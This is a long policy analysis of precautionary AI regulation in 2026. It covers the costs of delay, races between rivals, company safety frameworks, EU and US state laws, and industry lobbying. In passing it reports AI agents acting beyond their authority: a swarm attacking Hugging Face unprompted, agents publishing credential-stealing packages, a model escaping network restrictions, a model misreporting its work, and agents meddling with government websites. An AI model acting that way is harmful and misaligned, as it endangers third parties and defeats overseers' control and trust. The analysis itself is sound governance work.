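Castro and McLaughlin's warning about lost benefits comes from their 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. In the worked example, the benefit lost to the delay is 10. The loss could be larger if the delayed model would have found a new antibiotic. If it were 100, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 6.25%.

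Some of these losses are irreversible too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some patients will die because of a delay. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible. An option-value calculation has to include both.

Regulation can also reduce innovation before it takes effect. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% once an extension of product liability became possible. A developer that expects repeated delays might similarly abandon a line of research, so a policy of delay may reduce innovation more than any one delay would.

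Acemoglu and Lensman reply that a short delay matters little when the technology is growing fast and its benefits will last. This argument is convincing for general prosperity but less so for patients, because their model has a single household that lives through the whole period and can enjoy the benefits later. A better answer for patients is to restrict only what is dangerous. A government could let hospitals use a model to read scans while keeping the model's full knowledge of pathogens from the public.

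Winter and Bullock would mostly avoid restrictions and spend public money on building the ability to regulate later. They want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers and build up testing before a crisis, since all of this takes years. This is also an option-value argument, but here the government pays to keep the option open and developers don't have to delay. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, which seems optimistic because their proposals include mandatory testing before release, and a company may have to wait for the results.

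### Rivals who go ahead anyway

The worked example assumes that there is no disaster if the developer holds back its model. But a rival may release a model with the same flaw during the three months. If the chance of this is 50%, the delay prevents only half as many disasters, and the threshold doubles to 1.25%. If the chance is 90%, the threshold rises to 6.25%. If the rival is certain to release, the delay prevents no disasters.

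These figures may make the delay look worse than it is. They keep the loss from delay at 10, but people who can use the rival's model lose less by waiting for this one. The figures also depend on both models being dangerous in the same way. If each has its own flaw, holding one back still removes one source of danger.

However, a rival also makes delay more costly for the developer. Suppose two developers have models with the same flaw, and the chance of danger is 2%. If both wait and test, they prevent harm worth 32 on average, and the delay costs each of them 10. If only one waits, it prevents no harm and loses 30 as customers leave for its rival, which gains 20. Each developer counts only half of the prevented harm, because the rest would fall on other people. The table shows one developer's result relative to what it would get if both released immediately.

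| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | +6 | −30 |
| Release | +20 | 0 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and get 0, although both would have got 6 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also makes. Each developer would gain by breaking a promise to wait, so a promise isn't enough without a penalty for releasing early.

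If each developer counted all the prevented harm, waiting together would be worth 22 to each, more than the 20 from releasing alone. Each would then want to wait if it could be sure the other was waiting too, so trustworthy inspectors might be enough to get both to wait. A rule that makes companies pay for the harm they cause can therefore help solve the competition problem. Its effect is limited for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

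Foreign rivals are harder to include in an agreement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, he has said that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, two three-month delays would use up a six-month lead.

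Amodei hopes slowing down would gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. By his own figures, this is longer than most or all of the American lead. An agreement among American companies could not provide that much time unless China slowed down too or the lead grew, and he proposes both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against model theft.

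### Public positions in 2026

Employees of the leading developers made the most direct use of the option-value argument. On 28 July, 1,134 of them, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). They believe the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately (Fortune, 2026), and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

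The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signers did not ask for a stop or a pause. People who disagree about whether to slow down now can therefore agree with the letter. It also does not specify what evidence should trigger a slowdown or who would decide.

Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress now, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement) and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety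 standards and pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators would serve as the inspectors that a joint delay needs. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported him.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals. Developers would have to assess risks before training or using advanced models internally, and the government could block models it considered unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Like the delay in the worked example, this wait would give people time to study a model before they rely on it for something they may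 be unable to reverse.

Some critics think this is too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. If it can't, Anthropic's attempt to lead the race and raise its standards also speeds up the development of AI that those standards cannot make safe.

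Others distrust the people who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries about regulators instead. He argues, according to Freedom Bunker, that Amodei has no plan for keeping them in check, and that regulating the largest developers would let those companies write the rules.

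Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown but accepts that a company should sometimes slow down by itself. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his argument that customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months without asking its competitors to do the same, which is evidence that a developer can sometimes wait alone. His argument is weaker for a disaster whose victims are not customers, or one too large for any company to pay for. He also supports independent evaluators, so his main disagreement with Amodei is about whether companies should have to slow down together.

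President Trump objects to precaution mainly on grounds of competition. The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and promised to oppose anything that would "stifle" it (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

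The Chinese response to Amodei was hostile too. The state-run newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The export controls Amodei wants would give American developers more time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to doubt that safety is the purpose. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

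## How companies and laws have put precaution into practice

Developers themselves wrote the first precautionary rules for frontier models. Later laws in California and New York mostly require developers to publish such rules and report serious incidents. The EU's law also lets officials keep a model off the market. Under all of these measures, the person who decides whether a danger is serious enough to act on usually works for the developer.

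### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that might cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a danger under these rules only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, a condition that applies the irreversibility argument for precaution.

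OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

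OpenAI staff begin with automated tests that have preset warning scores. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory trial. The group bases its recommendation on all the evidence, not just the test scores. OpenAI's management can accept or reject the recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee.

Under the framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without requiring proof of danger. It treats test results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cyber capabilities in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The small, disputed trial in the invented case would probably have triggered safeguards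 under this practice.

As an exception, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

### Astra and the pauses of 2026

The Critical threshold had its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not yet claim that Astra could do either, but it paused internal work with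 Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

Work that met the new requirements continued, so this was not a full halt. The framework arguably permits that, since the halt it requires lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and eleven days after the Astra announcement it was still promising a revision.

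OpenAI made that promise in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The delays were costly, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The pause was only partly precautionary, because the attack on Hugging Face had already exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems.

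OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI acted on a suspicion that its later tests confirmed, and it accepted a real delay. It also set the new requirements itself and judged that it had met them.

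On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation or report accurately on its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

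The second decision did not depend on a capability threshold, so OpenAI was more cautious than its thresholds required. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman said the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case therefore provides little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers wanted but that endangered other people.

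By November the company had added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Staff also prepare safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next stage. This moves the burden of proof towards the people who want to proceed, though they and the reviewers work for the same company. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement is apparently not automatic.

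### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

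The change responds to the problem of rivals who go ahead anyway. But the trigger now depends on rivals' progress as well as on the model, and Anthropic has to judge how large its lead is. When the leading models are only a few months apart, the company could nearly always conclude that its lead is too small. OpenAI's exception is narrower as written, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model.

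### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers before anyone has found a danger in a particular model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

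The Act leaves most of the detail to other documents. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission has also published guidelines on how it interprets the law. Neither document binds companies or courts, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, but the Commission's interpretation matters because it is the only enforcer.

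The duty to report covers only "serious" incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition badly because the company probably isn't critical infrastructure, and "property" in this part of the law seems to mean physical objects.

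The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. LawAI argues that the guidelines also cover attacks by a model, because their examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. No court has confirmed this interpretation, but it suits the duty's purpose of keeping regulators informed.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal credentials. LawAI says legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

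It is similarly unclear whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally, because it applies to models on the EU market. An internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the most natural basis for a duty to report the incident to the Commission. If every model involved had been internal, OpenAI could have argued that it had no such duty.

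### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The law can therefore make a company's voluntary promises enforceable, but the company writes those promises and can revise them.

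Enforcement may also depend on which document contains the promise. Besides its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates its practices to SB 53 and the EU Code and includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has neither category, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from it in 2025 because the harm did not meet the framework's definition of severe. An official who wanted to enforce the rule about halting development would probably first have to show that it was part of the framework OpenAI had published under the law.

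SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. This duty usually applies only after somebody has been hurt. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Incidents in the law's catastrophic risk category must involve 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

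The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control. Even then, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI doubts that a developer can judge this with confidence. An agent that escapes from its test environment and attacks another company will often fall outside the definition. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public data do not show whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was that large.

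California's executive order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report a list of events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's circumvention of its controls, whether or not they caused harm. It also proposes giving the emergency office power to investigate. The office currently receives a short description of the incident and cannot use SB 53 to demand a technical inquiry.

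New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A short reporting deadline gives officials a better chance to act while an incident is still developing. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses the duties of frontier developers.

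### Federal pressure without a published rule

None of these laws produced the strictest American measures of 2026, which were the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The export controls ended public access to both Anthropic models only ten days after President Trump signed the order that disclaimed any compulsory licence. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

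In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licence in practice. The think tank often criticises the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the unpublished framework for reviewing models. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the White House discussed this framework with leading developers on 4 August.

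Holding back a model because of what it might do is precautionary, but nobody outside the talks knows what evidence triggers a restriction or what a developer must show to have it lifted. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials treat comparable cases alike, which is the European Commission's test for precaution.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

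The text has 308 words and asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
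4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The accord has no trigger in the usual sense, because its controls are meant to operate all the time. It doesn't require a company to delay a model that fails an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also has no common test method and no government-appointed auditor. For now, the signatories will write the standards they must follow. They agreed to meet regularly to develop them, and the standards may later become law or regulation.

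Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. When the news agency AP asked how the administration would monitor compliance, the White House did not answer directly. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told AP that the voluntary commitments of the Biden years had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

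Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had meddled with government websites. The White House responded that notifying the government was "not optional", although none of the accord's four layers covers such reporting. Officials evidently expect more of the signatories than the accord specifies, and the companies have to talk to them to find out what else they expect.

The accord has had some effect on practice. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented them as fulfilling its commitments. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally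 confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi considers the work valuable but says it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Where discretion remains

| Measure | Trigger | Action required | Who decides | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Model reaches, or seems likely to reach, High or Critical | Safeguards before release; for Critical, also during development | OpenAI's management, advised by its safety group | No penalty in the framework itself |
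| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic's own assessment of risk, and its lead over rivals | Published safety plans and risk reports; no general promise to pause | Anthropic | No penalty in the policy itself |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Provider first, then the Commission | Fines or market restrictions |
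| California's SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ operations; critical safety incident | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Developer first, then the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developer; safety incident | Publish protocols; report within 72 hours | Developer first, then the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
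| White House accord | None; controls apply continuously | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | Each signatory | None |

Some of this discretion is deliberate. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a required test, with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mainly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood and developers know most about how to reduce them. The paper makes this conditional on regulators and outside experts closely watching how companies comply, and on governments urgently building up their own expertise. Without that oversight and expertise, developers are left to decide what a broad principle means.

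The wording of a threshold can leave developers room for interpretation. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to exploit "many" well-protected systems but gives no number. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the framework has no figure for how much is enough. LawAI's list of reportable events would leave developers less room for interpretation in California. LawAI also proposes letting the emergency office add new kinds of incident by regulation, which would give companies a reason to lobby that office.

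The choice of test can matter as much as the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws and added assessments by experts. These sensible decisions led to a stricter classification, but a developer that wanted a milder one could use the same freedom to choose easier tests or stop testing early. California's law has this weakness in its reports on internal use. Large developers must send the state summaries of whatever assessments they choose to conduct, so a company that assesses its models less carefully has less to disclose.

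Officials also choose whether to enforce a law. The Commission can stop at a request for information or go on to an evaluation and a fine. It has indicated that for companies that signed the Code, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. In California, a violation leads to a financial penalty only if the attorney general sues. A developer can try to influence these decisions through lawyers and technical arguments long after the legislature has voted. It will argue better if it employs people who know how the officials read the law and which tests they trust.

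## How lobbying changes precautionary rules

A developer that wants a milder rule can ask for one at every stage, from first draft to signature. Lawmakers sometimes agree because the developer has found a mistake in the draft, and sometimes because they fear its money or depend on its knowledge. The final text can look the same either way, which makes it hard to tell useful advice from harmful influence.

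### What counts as regulatory capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A developer that persuades lawmakers to correct a badly written definition has influenced policy, but this isn't capture because the public benefits. If lawmakers pass a weak law because they underestimate a danger, the policy has failed, but it is capture only if industry influenced them.

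A lenient rule may be correct, so anyone who alleges capture has to show that a stricter rule would have been better and that companies prevented it. Suppose a bill would require a three-month delay for the larger trial in the invented case, and the developer persuades lawmakers to cut it to two weeks. The public loses nothing if the developer showed them that a well-designed trial takes only two weeks. But if two weeks is too short and lawmakers gave way because the developer threatened to leave the state, both conditions are met.

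The first of these is hard to show because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts and got 14 different goals, though nearly all the experts included preventing harm. A change to a single precautionary clause is easier to judge, because one can ask whether it makes a severe, irreversible harm more likely and whether anything else in the law makes up for it.

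Governments also need some of the information developers give them. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues in Chalfant's *Debatable* (2026) that officials often don't know which questions to ask about AI, and that rules written without the industry's expertise could do harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, agrees that governments should collect information from companies but thinks companies should not write the rules. The two positions are compatible, at least in principle, because a developer can share its test results without helping to decide which results are good enough.

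An older theory of capture concerns rules that are too strict. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and that regulators run it "primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). An established company may welcome an expensive licence if smaller rivals can't afford one. Many people in AI policy use "capture" in this sense, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and in one of those an economist doubted that regulation would add much of a barrier when training a model may cost billions of dollars.

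Under Stigler's theory of capture, a developer's support for a strict law is suspicious, while under the other theory its opposition is. A critic who uses both theories can find capture whichever position a developer takes, so it is better to look at who gains from a particular clause.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans who worked in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence on academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in 9.

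Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose the race with China, or steering discussions toward technical details that the companies understand better. Some also worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would determine what later laws require. This has partly happened, since California's SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow frameworks they write themselves. Wei and colleagues point out that self-regulation can be beneficial, and a law based on practices already in use may well be better than one that legislators invent.

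Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They gave that answer more than two years ago, before most of the laws and nearly all of the election spending. The sample was small and came partly from referrals. Wei and colleagues also showed the interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some answers. The figure of 15 out of 17 measures expert concern and cannot show how often agenda-setting works.

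In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on which mechanisms to record.

The count depends heavily on which articles Birhane and colleagues read. Of the 100, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, and 75 were Reuters stories sampled from periods around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The list of mechanisms is also very broad, and includes exaggerating what AI can do and disregarding existing laws, which a company can do without changing any policy. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much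 capture occurs, yet they urge the public to treat it as an emergency. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that journalists report many kinds of conduct that could lead to capture.

Federal agencies often publish a proposed rule or a set of questions and invite written comments. Companies might use these comments for "information capture", overwhelming officials with technical material that only the industry can interpret. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested this mechanism more directly. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

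Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

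But citations are an imperfect measure of influence. A developer may be the only party that knows how its model behaves, so officials may accept its claims even when it cites no sources. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, which suggests that companies leave some of their legal argument to the associations. The study also did not check whether any agency changed its mind. For federal rules in general, Tran and colleagues describe research by Love on 854 rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

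### Lobbyists and company spending

In 2025, 26% of federal lobbyists (3,570 of 13,699) worked on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles, up from 11% in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found this by searching lobbying disclosures for *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings on these issues.

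Only a small part of this lobbying concerns precaution. Intuit, which makes tax software, had more AI lobbyists than Amazon, and other clients came from health care, finance and defence. Many of the lobbyists also work on other issues. But the search missed lobbying that companies described in vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure". Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025.

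The frontier developers' own spending is much smaller but growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's spending rose to nearly $2 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to company filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

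Infobae's headline figure of $7.5 million is an estimate by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and includes spending by the chipmaker Nvidia. The three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, because Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying and the two developers do not. Meta spent far more than either developer, with totals of $7.1 million in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), though it also lobbies on social media and many other issues.

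At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together would spend about $14.6 million a year on federal lobbying. That is roughly equal to the total fiscal 2026 funding of CAISI, the American testing centre, by the higher count.

Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not what it asked for. OpenAI's latest filing lists cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Developers might need that protection to agree to delay their models together, but it could also help them coordinate against a regulator. Anthropic lobbies for some safety rules and spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Wei and colleagues note that many companies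 that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Developers' executives and investors spent far more on elections than the companies did on lobbying. They mostly used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, favours light federal regulation, while Public First, whose donors include Amodei, favours stricter rules. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic itself has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections.

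NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The best-known contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June, in which Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost despite having the larger sum on his side, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race.

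The race may still have affected other legislators. A politician considering sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. No study has yet measured whether this discourages anyone. The race also hurt the industry, because Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. This makes their win records hard to interpret. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, but many were in safe seats. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won.

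The industry did badly in close races. AI and cryptocurrency groups, counted together, were on the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The AI groups' largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' opposition to data centres helped shape several contests, and Democrats won control of Congress.

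A winning candidate may not support the donor's position, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then came out in favour of state AI laws that the group's funders oppose. But a company that wants no federal law has to persuade only 41 senators, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as the group's spokesman pointed out after the election.

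### California's SB 1047

To find out whether a company changed a particular rule, one has to compare drafts, because spending totals cannot show this. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, cited by Tran and colleagues, warns that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. The evidence is stronger if the company made a specific request before the change, and stronger still if the official who made the change credits the company.

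Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and Wiener announced amendments on 15 August.

| Subject | Earlier text | Anthropic's position in July | Text after August |
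|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | The state could seek penalties for inadequate precautions | Narrow this greatly and focus on actual catastrophes | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with some of its work moved to an existing agency |
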